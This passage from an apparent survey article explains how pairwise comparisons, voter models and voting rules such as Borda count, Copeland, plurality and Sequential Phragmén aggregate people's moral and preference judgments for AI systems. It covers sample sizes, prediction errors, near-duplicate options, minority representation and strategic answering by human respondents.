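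Better methods need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats. If *p* is a person's chance of choosing A, then β times the utility difference is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which equals the infinite sum

(*p* − (1 − *p*)) + (*p*² − (1 − *p*)²)/2 + (*p*³ − (1 − *p*)³)/3 + …

Repeated answers can give an unbiased estimate of each term. For example, *p*³ is the chance of choosing A three times in a row. With ℓ answers, we can estimate the first ℓ terms, and the sum of the remaining terms shrinks exponentially as ℓ grows.

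Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can improve on log(1/Δ) by more than a constant factor. One can learn only the population averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^ℓ from ℓ answers per person. Two populations can have the same values for all of these averages and still differ on which option has the higher average utility.

A randomized version reduces the average workload by drawing a random, usually small, number of repeats for each person. It gives later terms extra weight to compensate for how few people reach them. The average number of repeats then stays below a constant however small Δ is, though the maximum still grows with log(1/Δ). In simulations with Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, the average ranged from 1 to 2.24. The number of people still has to grow roughly as 1/Δ².

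These results treat β as known and fixed, and the constants depend heavily on it. Aiyer and Shao give a formula for the number of repeats needed to keep the bias from the missing terms to at most Δ/8. At β = 1, the formula gives 12 repeats for Δ = 0.1 and 18 for Δ = 0.01. At β = 5, it gives about 380 and 640. More repeats are needed at β = 5 because a person who chooses the same option 99.3% of the time departs from it only about once in 150 answers, so a few repeats can't distinguish that person from someone who departs from it once in 50. Other methods may need fewer repeats, but asking anybody the same moral question hundreds of times is impractical.

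### Will people answer afresh?

Aiyer and Shao assume that each repeated answer is an independent draw with the same chance *p*. This is implausible for moral questions, because someone who has just chosen the younger of two patients will probably remember doing so and may want to be consistent. If people always repeat their first answer, asking someone a hundred times gives no more information than asking once.

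If people partly remember their earlier answers, the method would overestimate the strength of their preferences. Suppose one of A's supporters answers the same question twice and, half the time, copies the first answer. This person would agree with themselves 93% of the time instead of 86%. Because the method assumes the two answers are independent, it would estimate their preference at 0.66 instead of 0.5.

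Gölz and colleagues' upper bounds for Borda count and maximal lotteries hold even if a person's answers to a repeated question are perfectly correlated. But correlation matters less for these methods because they don't use repeated answers to measure the strength of a preference.

When Boerstler and colleagues asked disguised versions of the same kidney questions on different days, people changed some of their answers to the hard ones, so they weren't only reciting from memory. But a change after several days could also mean that a person has reconsidered the question, which would appear in the model as a weak preference. A survey could instead ask about different dilemmas that involve the same trade-off, but this assumes that people see them as equivalent.

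Even knowing only that two answers came from the same person can help. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that no method can learn average utility from anonymous answers in general. They then pair each answer with another from the same person and use the pairs to make an approximate correction for part of the error in a common training method.

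### Replacing repeated answers with assumptions

One answer from each person can be enough if people's preferences vary in a regular enough way. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the population's average. This means that for every person who likes an option more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Under this assumption, the option that wins most comparisons also has the higher average utility.

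Aouad and colleagues' method, the *sign estimator*, picks the scoring function whose ranking of the options agrees with the most individual answers. This is the same as the fewest-conflicts method, but with a new justification. Standard fitting also adjusts the scores to match how often each option wins, and Aouad and colleagues show that this gives less weight to people with strong preferences when feature differences follow a normal distribution. A person's weight depends on how variable their choices are, so someone who is almost certain of every answer gets almost no weight.

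For utilities that are weighted sums of features, the sign estimator's error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^(1/3), where *n* is the number of answers, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers. The best earlier methods that were equally general had an error of order 1/*n*^(1/*k*), where *k* is the number of features. At that rate, halving the error with the Moral Machine's 22 features would take about four million times as many answers.

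Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on simulated people modelled on real ones, without forcing their preferences to be symmetric. It reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%. But it can't help when a minority cares much more than the majority. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of people mildly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. Standard fitting chooses the majority's option, no matter how strong the minority's preference is. The sign estimator would too, because that option still wins most comparisons, and the same is true of A and B.

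Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, instead assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. One comparison per person is then enough to find the option with the highest average utility, provided that researchers can ask about every possible combination of feature differences. If the questions cover all directions evenly, the difference in features between the chosen and rejected options, averaged over questions, points in the direction of a person's weights. Since everyone's weights have the same size, averaging over people as well gives the direction of the population's average weights.

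One comparison per person still can't show how far people differ. Either two comparisons per person or a single question that also asks whether the preference is strong or weak reveals the whole distribution of weights. A designer could then look for an option that does well on average without leaving some people very dissatisfied. The graded question avoids the problem of memory, but it assumes that people mean the same thing by "strong".

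Another option is to use what is known about the respondents. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses one comparison per person to learn a policy that can treat groups of users differently. The policy achieves the distortion bound of maximal lotteries within every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, the group's distortion approaches 1.

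In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the approach had a distortion of 1.08 in the worst-off group, compared with 1.28 for a single policy based on maximal lotteries. The required number of respondents grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but covering a group that makes up 1% of the population takes about 100 times as many respondents in total as covering one that includes everybody. The approach is better suited to choosing coffees or chatbot responses than to allocating kidneys, because a kidney exchange can't give each group of citizens its own rule for allocating the same organs.

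According to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, comparisons without further assumptions reveal the chance that one option wins against another in a given context. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the set of scores whose predicted chances come closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that people compare often. If no set of scores fits exactly, more data doesn't remove the mismatch. In one simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted chances were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when a Bradley–Terry model could fit the data and 6.6 points when it could not.

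A good fit doesn't show that the scores are average utilities, either. With only A and B, a Bradley–Terry model fits the 55.7% perfectly and gives A the higher score.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that how much a model learns from a given number of comparisons depends on which pairs are compared. They trained scoring models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets and tested all four on general-purpose instructions. Two data sets with many safety questions produced accuracies of 74% and 75%. A third, with comparisons more relevant to the test, produced 78%, even though the differences between its scores were smaller. This suggests that a large survey about one kind of moral trade-off may be a poor guide to others.

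### Should strong preferences count for more?

The case for B assumes that one person's preference of 1 is twice as strong as another's preference of 0.5, but comparisons can't establish this. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the product of β and the utility difference affects a person's answers, so someone with strong preferences who answers carelessly can give the same answers as someone with weak preferences who answers carefully. Researchers avoid this problem by giving everyone the same β, which in effect assumes that people who answer more consistently have stronger preferences.

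The choice of scale can also reverse the result. If each person's favourite is worth 1 and the other option 0, A's average utility is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. With two options, this scaling turns average utility into majority rule, though some would call it a fair way to give everyone an equal say. Ge and colleagues use a less drastic scaling, which lets a person care more about one feature than another but doesn't let anyone care more overall than anyone else.

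Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if individuals and society all choose rationally between risky options, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it can't settle how to compare one person's utility with another's.

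Shirali and colleagues give another argument for averages. Comparisons reveal differences between a person's utilities, but not their level. Adding the same amount to all of one person's utilities changes neither their answers nor the order of the averages. But it can change which option is best for the worst-off person, so comparisons alone can't identify that option. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem, and they consider equal weights the natural choice. This shows only that averages suit the available data. Someone who thinks a policy should protect the worst-off has a reason to collect better data.

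The strength of a preference may also be irrelevant to moral judgments. People with strong preferences about coffee have more to gain or lose, but a survey respondent who judges between two kidney patients usually gains or loses nothing. Feeling strongly that heavy drinkers should wait doesn't change what the transplant is worth to either patient, and a rule that counted strength would give fanatics extra influence. It would also reward exaggeration if respondents knew how a graded question worked.

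Ignoring strength also has a drawback, because a designer might reasonably want hesitant answers, like some of those in Keswani and colleagues' interviews, to count for less. That is a reason to measure confidence, which isn't the same as strength of feeling. A person can be quite sure that one patient has a slightly better claim, or care deeply about a choice and still not know which answer is right. The Bradley–Terry model has a single number for how reliably someone chooses an option, so it can't separate confidence from strength of feeling.

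## Which voting rules tolerate errors in the data and the models?

When a dilemma has three or more options, a designer has to choose a voting rule, and the ballots will be imperfect. They come from a sample of people instead of everybody, and in a virtual democracy they are also a program's predictions of how those people would vote. A rule tolerates these errors if it usually gives the same result as it would with everybody's true rankings.

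### How many ballots does it take to find the winner?

Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, analyse the obvious method of collecting full rankings from a random sample and announcing the sample's winner. The number of ballots needed depends on the *margin of victory*, μ, the smallest share of the population's ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner. If a single voter could change the result, every ballot would have to be counted to be sure of the winner.

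With two options, the number of ballots needed is of order ln(1/δ)/μ², and no method can do better. With more options, the number depends on the voting rule, and the table shows how many ballots are enough when μ is at least 10% and δ = 0.05. Copeland's rule, a pairwise-majority rule, ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

| Voting rule | 5 options | 10 options | 100 options |
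|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | 738 | 738 | 738 |
| Borda count | 2,400 | 2,700 | 3,700 |
| Copeland's rule | 186,000 | 269,000 | 713,000 |
| Instant runoff | 40,000 | 245,000 | 154 million |

The Borda and Copeland rows use formulas from a thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017). The Borda formula is 9·ln(2*q*/δ)/(2μ²), where *q* is the number of options. The other rows combine Bhattacharyya and Dey's arguments with standard bounds on sampling error.

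Plurality needs no extra ballots for extra options because the shares of first places add up to 100%, so only a few options can have shares large enough for a serious sampling error. Many options can have high Borda scores at once, so any of 100 options could score too high in the sample by chance. Bhattacharyya and Dey prove that Borda count needs at least on the order of ln(*q*)/μ² ballots. For instant runoff, a mistake in any round of elimination could change the winner, so the proof requires accurate counts for every set of options that might remain. Instant runoff may need far fewer ballots than this proof uses, since its only known lower bound is the one for two options.

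The margin usually matters more than the number of options. Among the 23 voters in the first section, C beat B by 25 Borda points to 24. If a large population split in the same proportions, changing 1.1% of the ballots would make B the winner. With a margin that small, the Borda formula requires about 182,000 ballots for just three options.

Researchers don't need to know the margin in advance. *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (De, Kar and Sanyal, 2026) describes a method for plurality that starts with a rough poll and repeatedly halves the tolerated error until the leader's advantage is clearly larger than the error. This adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of ballots. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) uses random ballots to estimate the margin itself. The 2026 paper also covers elections in which the option that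 wins the most districts wins overall. If the districts were countries, the number of answers needed would still be of order 1/μ², apart from logarithmic factors, however many countries took part.

These bounds apply to voter models as well as to people. For a choice among ten options with a 10% margin, a random sample of about 2,700 of Noothigattu and colleagues' 1.3 million voter models would be enough to find the Borda winner.

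Surveys about dilemmas rarely collect full rankings, which favours Borda count. An option's Borda score is the number of comparisons it wins, so researchers can estimate it by asking each person about one random pair. Such comparisons can't reveal the plurality winner. Suppose half of a population ranks the options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts B first. Every pair also splits evenly if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, but then nobody puts A first. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) characterizes which scoring rules researchers can compute when each voter ranks only a few options, and warns about plurality and instant runoff in particular.

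### When the voter models make mistakes

Collecting more ballots doesn't help if the ballots are wrong. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* while building the system that allocates donations for 412 Food Rescue. The system predicts how each stakeholder would rank hundreds of possible recipients.

The *Mallows model*, a 1957 formula for random rankings, represents the prediction errors. Each person has a true ranking. A predicted ranking that puts *d* pairs of options in the wrong order has probability proportional to φ^*d*, where φ is between 0 and 1. Predictions are almost always perfect when φ is near 0 and random when φ is 1. With three options and φ = 0.5, the program predicts the correct ranking 38% of the time and its exact reverse 5% of the time. It puts a given pair of neighbouring options in the wrong order 33% of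 the time, and the top and bottom options 24% of the time.

The voter models for food donations predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. Converting this figure to φ requires assuming how far apart the compared options were in the ranking. If they were neighbours, φ would be 0.11, and the program would almost never confuse options 30 places apart. Kahng and colleagues wanted to allow for noisier predictions, so they assumed the 90% applied to comparisons between a person's top option and the one in place κ. If κ is 10, φ is about 0.71, and the program swaps neighbours 42% of the time.

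Their Theorem 1 shows that under Borda count, if the true average scores of two options differ by enough, the chance that the predicted rankings put them in the wrong order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The required difference is of order κ·ln κ and doesn't depend on the number of voters or options. The proof relies on options rarely moving far in any one predicted ranking. The chance that an option rises by *s* or more places is at most φ^*s*/(1 − φ), and the same limit applies to falling. For the average score to change by *s*, many voters' predictions would have to be far off in the same direction.

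Theorem 2 shows that pairwise-majority rules have no such guarantee. For any φ between 0 and 1 and any set of three or more options, there are populations with clear majorities in which the predictions will almost certainly change the ranking.

In a small example of their construction, 900 voters rank three options and φ = 0.5. Of these voters, 500 rank the options A, B, C and 400 rank them B, C, A.

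| | True rankings | Predicted rankings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins, 500 to 400 | B wins, 471 to 429 |
| A against C | A wins, 500 to 400 | A wins, 514 to 386 |
| B against C | B wins, 900 to 0 | B wins, 600 to 300 |
| Borda scores of A, B and C | 1,000, 1,300 and 400 | 943, 1,071 and 686 |

Every pairwise-majority rule ranks A first when given the true rankings but B first when given the average predictions. A's supporters place it just above B, so the program swaps the two on a third of their ballots. A's opponents place it two places below B, so the program makes the opposite mistake on only 24% of theirs. Adding voters makes the wrong result more likely. B beats A in the predictions about 94% of the time with 900 voters, and is practically certain to with 9,000 voters in the same proportions. The predictions preserve A's majority only if the program orders neighbouring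 options correctly more than about 87% of the time.

Borda count gives the same order in both columns because, with three options, prediction errors pull all average scores towards the middle by the same factor (0.43 here).

But in this example Borda count chooses B even from the true rankings, although a majority (500 of the 900 people) consider A the best option. The theorem guarantees only that Borda count on the predictions will usually agree with Borda count on the true rankings. Switching to Borda count therefore wouldn't help someone who thinks A should win, though improving the voter models might.

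Kahng and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. They drew the true rankings from around one shared order, or from a mixture of that order and its reverse, and then added Mallows errors. When the voters shared one order, Borda count made no mistakes for φ up to 0.3, and at φ = 0.4 it reversed the closest pairs less than 1% of the time. At φ = 0.9 it did little better than chance on the closest pairs, but for every φ the error rate fell quickly as the gap between the options' true scores grew. The simulations tested only Borda count, so the evidence that it is better than other rules comes from the theorems.

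Both theorems assume that the program's errors are independent across voters, but real voter models may share errors. If all of them leave out a feature that people care about, they will misplace the same options in the same direction, and no voting rule can average out these errors. The hierarchical models described earlier could also have this problem, because they pull everyone's predictions towards the group average.

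The food donation system uses Borda count, partly because it is easy to explain. When a dispatcher clicks on a recommended recipient, the program displays that recipient's average predicted rank among donors, recipients, volunteers and employees.

### Why merging the voters makes most rules agree

Noothigattu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Their theorem applies after the program has merged all voters into a single model of a standard type, so the only variation left in the rankings comes from that model's random noise.

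Suppose the merged model gives options A, B and C the scores 3, 2 and 1, and an option's chance of coming first among those not yet ranked is proportional to its score. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings. Out of every 60 rankings, it produces on average:

| A above B | Number | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | B, A, C | 15 |
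| A, C, B | 10 | B, C, A | 5 |
| C, A, B | 6 | C, B, A | 4 |

In every row, the ranking with A above B is more common than the same ranking with A and B swapped. Noothigattu and colleagues say that A *swap-dominates* B if every ranking with A above B is at least as common as its swapped counterpart. In the standard models, an option swap-dominates every option with a lower average utility.

The theorem covers rules with two properties. A rule is *monotonic* if moving an option up on some ballots never hurts it, and *neutral* if it treats all options alike. Plurality, Borda count and Copeland's rule have both properties. (Instant runoff isn't monotonic.)

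To see why such rules agree, suppose one of them accepted B but rejected A in the table above. If we exchange A and B on the surplus ballots in each row (5, 5 and 2), B only moves up and A only moves down, so a monotonic rule must still accept B and reject A. But this also swaps the numbers in the two columns, so the new ballots are the original ones with the names A and B exchanged. A neutral rule must therefore accept A, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any pair, so every such rule accepts the option with the highest average utility.

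*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) proves similar results with weaker conditions. For example, it can be enough that A beats B head to head, or that A appears in the top *j* places at least as often as B for every *j*.

The two results don't conflict, because Kahng and colleagues keep the voters separate until the vote. In the 900-voter example, neither A nor B swap-dominates the other. The ranking A, B, C is more common than B, A, C, which favours A, but B, C, A is more common than A, C, B, which favours B. This kind of disagreement makes voting rules diverge, and merging the voters removes it before the vote. The designer still chooses one way of aggregating over others by deciding to average the weights.

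Averaging the voter models into one made little difference to the outcomes on Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues created 3,000 test dilemmas, sampled rankings from the individual voter models and found the Borda winner for each dilemma. The merged model chose the same option 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. Both results come from the same voter models, each based on about 14 answers, so their agreement doesn't measure how often either would match a real vote.

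The merged model also hides how divided people are. If half of a population gives youth a weight of +3 and the other half gives it −3, the average is zero, the same as in a population where nobody cares about age.

### Fitting one model to everyone is Borda count

A designer can skip the voter models and fit one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's comparisons, as developers of language models usually do. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, so this method is also a voting rule.

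Suppose the program knows what share of people prefer each option to each other option, and can give every option any score *r*. Fitting chooses the scores that make the comparisons most probable. At the best fit, a tiny change in the score of option *y* makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) is zero. This gives

average over *z* of *P*(*y* beats *z*) = average over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)),

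where *z* is a randomly drawn option, σ is the logistic function, and an option ties with itself. The left side is *y*'s average win rate, which ranks options exactly as Borda count does if all pairs are equally common. The right side increases with *r*(*y*), and it is the same function for every option because everyone faces the same list of opponents. An option with a higher win rate must therefore have a higher score. The equation goes back to work on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

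For the 23 voters in the first section, the fitted scores are about −0.17 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.12 for C, in the same order as their Borda scores of 20, 24 and 25. The model predicts that 44% of people prefer A to B, but 52% do. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so the model must get at least one pair wrong.

Some developers first replace the individual answers to each comparison with the majority's answer, in order to remove noise. This changes the voting rule. Every share becomes 0% or 100%, so an option's average win rate becomes the share of opponents that it beats, and the model ranks options by Copeland's rule. In the 900-voter example, a model fitted to the individual answers ranks B first, while a model fitted to the majority answers ranks A first. (The second fit needs a penalty on large scores, because otherwise they would grow without limit.)

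Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over those with stronger support from a narrower majority. In the example, 400 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Developers settle the moral question of whether B is the better choice when they decide how to process the labels. Using majority labels also introduces a rule to which Theorem 2 of Kahng and colleagues applies. If the individual answers came from imperfect voter models, taking majorities could turn modest errors into a confident wrong answer.

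### Near-duplicate options

An option's win rate depends on its opponents, so adding options can change a Borda result even if nobody changes their mind. In a food-donation version of an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half of the respondents rank a shelter first, a pantry second and a school third, and the other half rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. With one ballot for each half, the pantry wins with 3 points, against 2 for the shelter and 1 for the school. Without the school, the pantry and the shelter would tie.

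Now suppose the list also includes two more branches of the same shelter, and everyone ranks them directly below the main one:

| Half of the respondents | Other half |
|---|---|
| Shelter | Pantry |
| Second branch | School |
| Third branch | Shelter |
| Pantry | Second branch |
| School | Third branch |

The shelter now wins by 6 points to the pantry's 5. Much of the shelter's gain comes from beating its own branches on every ballot. If respondents were evenly split over which branch was best, the pantry would still win, but its lead in average win rate would fall from 25 to 12.5 percentage points.

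This problem is common in language-model training, because a model asked for several replies often paraphrases the same answer. The number of paraphrases then affects the learned scores, although it has nothing to do with what people want. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a requirement called robustness to approximate clones. A near-copy of an option should get almost the same score as the original, and adding it should leave all other scores almost unchanged. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting does not meet this requirement.

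Halpern and colleagues explain a proposed correction that gives less weight to options in crowded regions. The program measures how similar options are, then weights each listed option by the share of all possible options that are closer to it than to any other listed option. Each comparison between two options then counts in proportion to the product of their weights. In the donation example, the three branches might share a weight of one third, with one third each for the pantry and the school. The pantry's weighted win rate is then 67%, the same as before the extra branches were added, and higher than the shelter's 61%.

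The correction depends on how the designer measures similarity. Two outcomes that differ only in whether a pedestrian crosses legally are nearly identical by most measures. Many Moral Machine respondents treated them very differently, so a designer who counts them as near-duplicates is making a moral judgment.

Changing the voting rule helps only partly. Under maximal lotteries, which have the best guarantee on average utility, exact copies of an option don't affect the result, but near-copies still can. A merged model like the one Noothigattu and colleagues use avoids the problem at decision time because each option's average utility doesn't depend on the other options on the list. Adding or removing losing options therefore can't change the winner.

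### When scores must be linear in the features

The proof that Bradley–Terry fitting matches Borda count assumes that each option's score can be set independently. A system that has to judge new dilemmas must instead calculate scores from features, often as a weighted sum, so changing one option's score also changes others.

With this restriction, the fitted model can contradict a unanimous preference, which no standard voting rule does. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that this can happen with linear scores and any of a broad family of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry.

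A small example has four options and two features. Group 1, with 60% of the population, gives the features weights of 2 and −1. Group 2, with the other 40%, gives them −1 and 2. Everyone compares every pair and always chooses the option they prefer.

| Option | Features | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average Borda score | Fitted linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
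| E | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | −0.007 |
| F | (3, 0) | 6 | −3 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| G | (0, −1) | 1 | −2 | 1.6 | 0.23 |

Everybody prefers E to D, and Borda count puts E in a tie for first place. Yet the best linear fit has weights of about 0.17 and −0.23, which put E last. The first weight is positive and the second negative, matching the larger group's preferences. Options differ by up to 3 on the first feature, so a small weight accounts for a 60–40 split. They differ by only about 1 on the second, so its weight has to be larger in size. E has equal amounts of both features, so the negative weight outweighs the positive one. The unanimous comparison between E and D hardly affects the fit because their features are similar.

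Collecting more answers wouldn't help, since the example already uses the exact shares for the whole population. Halpern and colleagues note that perfect unanimity is rare in practice, but the same mechanism can override large majorities, as in the Moral Machine dilemma with the pregnant woman and the cat. Extra features fixed that case, but Halpern and colleagues cite work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to more flexible classes of scores.

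Averaging separate voter models, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, avoids this failure if the voter models are right. If E scores higher than D under every person's weights, it also scores higher under the average of those weights. In the example, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, which give E a score of 0.1 and D a score of 0. But this depends on learning each person's weights well enough to predict that they prefer E, which takes many more answers per person than fitting one model to everyone.

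## What happens to minority views when judgments are aggregated?

Noothigattu and colleagues' system averages the weights in everyone's voter models. If 30% of people share a minority view, their weights make up 30% of the average, but *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that they get their way in fewer than 30% of the cases where they disagree with the rest. If people answer strategically, the minority can lose all of those cases.

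### How averaging shrinks a minority's share

Feffer and colleagues model a population as a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. A list of weights can be treated as an arrow, and only its direction affects which option wins. They give all arrows the same length and assume that options are equally likely to differ in any direction. The share of dilemmas on which two groups disagree is then the angle between their arrows divided by 180°, so groups whose arrows are at right angles disagree on half of all dilemmas.

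The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows, closer to the majority's. The share of disputed dilemmas on which the average matches the minority's view equals the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

| Minority's share of the population | Wins if groups disagree on 1/3 of dilemmas | On 1/2 | On 2/3 | On 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
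| 10% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% | 21% | 13% |
| 40% | 39% | 37% | 34% | 26% |

The minority does worst when the groups disagree most. If the arrows for the two groups' weights point in nearly opposite directions, averaging in the minority's arrow mostly shortens the majority's instead of turning it, and length doesn't affect decisions. A designer who knew the groups could correct for this by giving the minority's weights a larger share of the average. For example, a 30% minority that disagrees with the majority on two-thirds of dilemmas would win 30% of those disputes if its weights counted for 37% of the average.

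This result comes from a simplified model, and Feffer and colleagues didn't measure the effect in real data. The effect may be small between countries in the Moral Machine data, since Chandak and colleagues found that their country models mostly favoured the same options when the options were random.

### When people answer strategically

Suppose a 70% majority cares only about giving kidneys to younger patients, and a 30% minority only about giving them to healthier ones. If everyone reports honestly, the average weights are 0.7 for youth and 0.3 for health. But the majority could pretend to prefer sicker patients and report 0.90 for youth and −0.43 for health. The average is then 0.63 for youth and zero for health, which is the policy the majority wants. The minority can't counter this, because no other report would bring the policy closer to its own view.

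Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the policy match the majority's true view. An *equilibrium* is a pair of reports, one from each group, that neither group can improve on by changing only its own. If the policy differs from the majority's true view, the majority can do better by changing its report, so the pair isn't an equilibrium. The majority therefore wins 100% of the disputes in every equilibrium.

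If groups don't randomize their reports, sometimes no equilibrium exists, so one group or the other always has a reason to change its report. This happens when the groups are similar in size and hold almost opposite views. With a 30% minority, the groups would have to disagree on at least 86% of dilemmas for this to happen.

Moral Machine visitors had little reason to lie, because no car was going to follow their answers. People would have a reason if a system allocated kidneys, though to benefit from lying they would also need to know roughly what everyone else was reporting. Real voter models are in one respect easier to manipulate than theoretical ones. The weights that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted grow as a person's answers become more consistent, so someone who answers consistently can pull the average further than someone whose answers vary.

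In the worst case, a single respondent can badly distort the result. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, construct an example in which one respondent disagrees with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. A method that maximizes estimated average utility then chooses a policy that achieves almost none of the available utility.

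Their remedy is to use cautious estimates and take the median of each weight instead of the average. An extreme report moves the median no further than a moderate one on the same side of it, so exaggeration gains little. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per person. But part of their bound on lost utility grows in proportion to the number of people, so doubling the respondents can require four times as many answers from each to keep that part constant. Medians are also worse than averages for minorities. In the two-group model, the median is always the majority's weight, so the majority wins every dispute even if everybody is honest.

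### Letting one random person decide

A *random dictatorship* draws one person at random and follows that person's view. Lying can't help, because your answers matter only if the system draws you, and then honest answers get you what you want. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average.

Random dictatorship overrides more people than majority rule does. In a 70–30 dispute, majority rule goes against 30% of the population, while random dictatorship goes against 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42% on average. For very small minorities, random dictatorship overrides nearly twice as many people as majority rule. *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) proves that when *m* equally weighted people judge the same dilemmas, the expected number of judgments random dictatorship overrides is at most 3 − 2/*m* times the minimum. No method that removes the incentive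 to lie can guarantee a lower factor for every rule class. The factor can approach three instead of two because the rule class may contain no policy that fits the chosen person well.

Feffer and colleagues cite older objections that letting a randomly drawn person decide leaves too much to chance and is unsuitable for momentous decisions. If the system draws one person for the whole policy, everyone may have to live with an eccentric's views. If it draws a new person for each dilemma, two identical patients can receive different treatment. The system also needs an accurate model of whomever it draws, since errors can't cancel out across people, and the 13 answers from a Moral Machine session are too few to build one.

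With three or more options, pooled comparisons also don't show how many people rank each option first, as the previous section explained. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to approximate these shares. An option's share of first places can't exceed the smallest share it wins in any head-to-head comparison, so the method picks each option with a probability proportional to that smallest share. For the 23 voters in the first section, this gives A 28%, B 38% and C 34%, while the true shares of first places are 35%, 39% and 26%.

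A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and 100,000 sampled comparisons. Every film had at least about 49% of its proportional chance of being chosen, whereas standard training and maximal lotteries gave some people's favourites no chance. But the chosen film beat a random one only 60% of the time, compared with 77% or 78% for the other two methods. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because no method can guarantee each option a fraction of its proportional share and also always choose an option that beats every other head to head.

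### Sharing out a sequence of decisions

If the same 51% of voters always vote together, majority rule gives them every decision. Chandak and colleagues study rules that take earlier decisions into account. Their basic requirement is that if a group of x% of voters agrees in every round, it must approve of at least x% of the decisions. The designer doesn't have to define the groups in advance.

One such rule, Sequential Phragmén, treats each decision as a load of 1 shared equally among its supporters, and picks the option that keeps the largest total load on any voter as low as possible. Suppose 70 voters always disagree with the other 30. Each decision adds 1/70 to every majority member's load if the majority wins, or 1/30 to every minority member's load if the minority wins. The majority wins the first two decisions. A third win would raise its members' loads to 3/70, which is more than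 1/30, so the minority wins the third. After ten decisions, the majority has won seven and the minority three. The rule works without knowledge of future dilemmas, which a driverless car wouldn't have.

Chandak and colleagues tested several voting rules with their 197 country models as voters. In each of 100 rounds, every model voted for its favourite among 100 options drawn from the 500 most divisive in a pool of 240,000. Five of the rules aim at proportionality, though two of them don't guarantee it. Compared with choosing the most popular option each time, these five spread satisfaction much more equally, and the country at the 25th percentile approved of more decisions. The single model for all countries, described earlier, did about as badly for minorities as choosing the most popular option.

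The test is encouraging but small. Each country had one vote regardless of its population, so the rules protected countries with unusual views, not minorities within countries. The satisfaction figures were also the models' predictions, and some countries had little more than 100 answers.

Chandak and colleagues explain that no proportional rule can prevent strategic answers. Under Sequential Phragmén, for example, voters can gain by pretending to oppose an option that will win anyway, because supporting a winner reduces their influence on later decisions.

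### How many members of a minority have to answer?

A designer can't protect a minority's view without knowing what it is. Estimating how a group splits on one dilemma to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires judgments from 738 of its members, the same number as for a whole population. If the group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample must contain about 14,800 people to include 738 members on average, and about 15,700 to be 95% sure of including that many. If the group makes up 1%, the sample must contain 73,800 people to include 738 members on average.

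*Oversampling* is much cheaper. A researcher can recruit 738 people from the 5% group and 738 from everyone else, or 1,476 in total, then weight each group's result by its real share to estimate the whole population's view. If 80% of the minority and 40% of the others choose option A, the estimate is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 40% = 42%. Without weights it would be 60%. If opinion within each group is about evenly split, the weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 815 random respondents, so the extra minority respondents are useful for estimating the minority's view but add little to the overall estimate.

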